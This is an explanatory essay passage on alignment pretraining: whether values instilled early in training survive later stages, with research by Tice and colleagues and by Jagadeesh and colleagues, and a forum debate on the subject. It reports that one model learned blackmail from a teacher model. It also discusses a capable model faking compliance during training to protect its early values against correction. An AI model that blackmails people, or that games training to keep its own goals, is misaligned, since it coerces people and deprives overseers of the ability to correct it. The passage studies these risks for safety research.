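If good values survive later training because the reward doesn't depend on them, bad ones should survive for the same reason. Flash learned to blackmail and to doubt the date from another Gemini model, which shows how a teacher model's flaws can enter seed data without anyone choosing them. Developers also change their minds about which behavior they want, as OpenAI did about short refusals.

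Later training does correct some early mistakes. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, a model trained on text about misaligned AI throughout pre-training ended up better aligned after SFT and DPO than one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for post-training to target. However, adding similar documents late in base-model training could leave a lasting increase in misaligned choices. Later stages may or may not correct an error, so relying on them to do so is risky.

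A more serious possibility is that a capable model would protect its early values. It might recognise that it is in training and behave as the reward requires while keeping its own preferences, which would leave RL with no bad behaviour to correct. Tice and colleagues argue that this is a reason to start post-training with values close to the intended ones, before the model acquires a wrong goal that it would protect. By the same reasoning, a mistake in those first values would be especially hard to undo. Tice and colleagues did not test either possibility, and their models were too small to do so.

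Robustness has a similar drawback. After OpenAI used RL to train a model on beneficial traits, Jagadeesh and colleagues found that the model was harder to push towards harmful behaviour with hostile prompts, and no harder to steer towards helpful health advice. A developer would want both results, but the researchers did not test whether the developer could still revise one of the trained traits after deciding it was mistaken.

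*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a forum post, warns that a capable model could recognise the synthetic documents as fabrications and come to distrust the people who made them. A reply to the post argues that a model without such early training would be more likely to resent what came later, and that developers can simply label the stories as synthetic. The reply also cites evidence that the apparent reliability of a document's source makes little difference to how well current models absorb its content. That evidence measures learning rather than distrust, which is a concern mainly for future models that better understand their own training, so present experiments provide little evidence about it.
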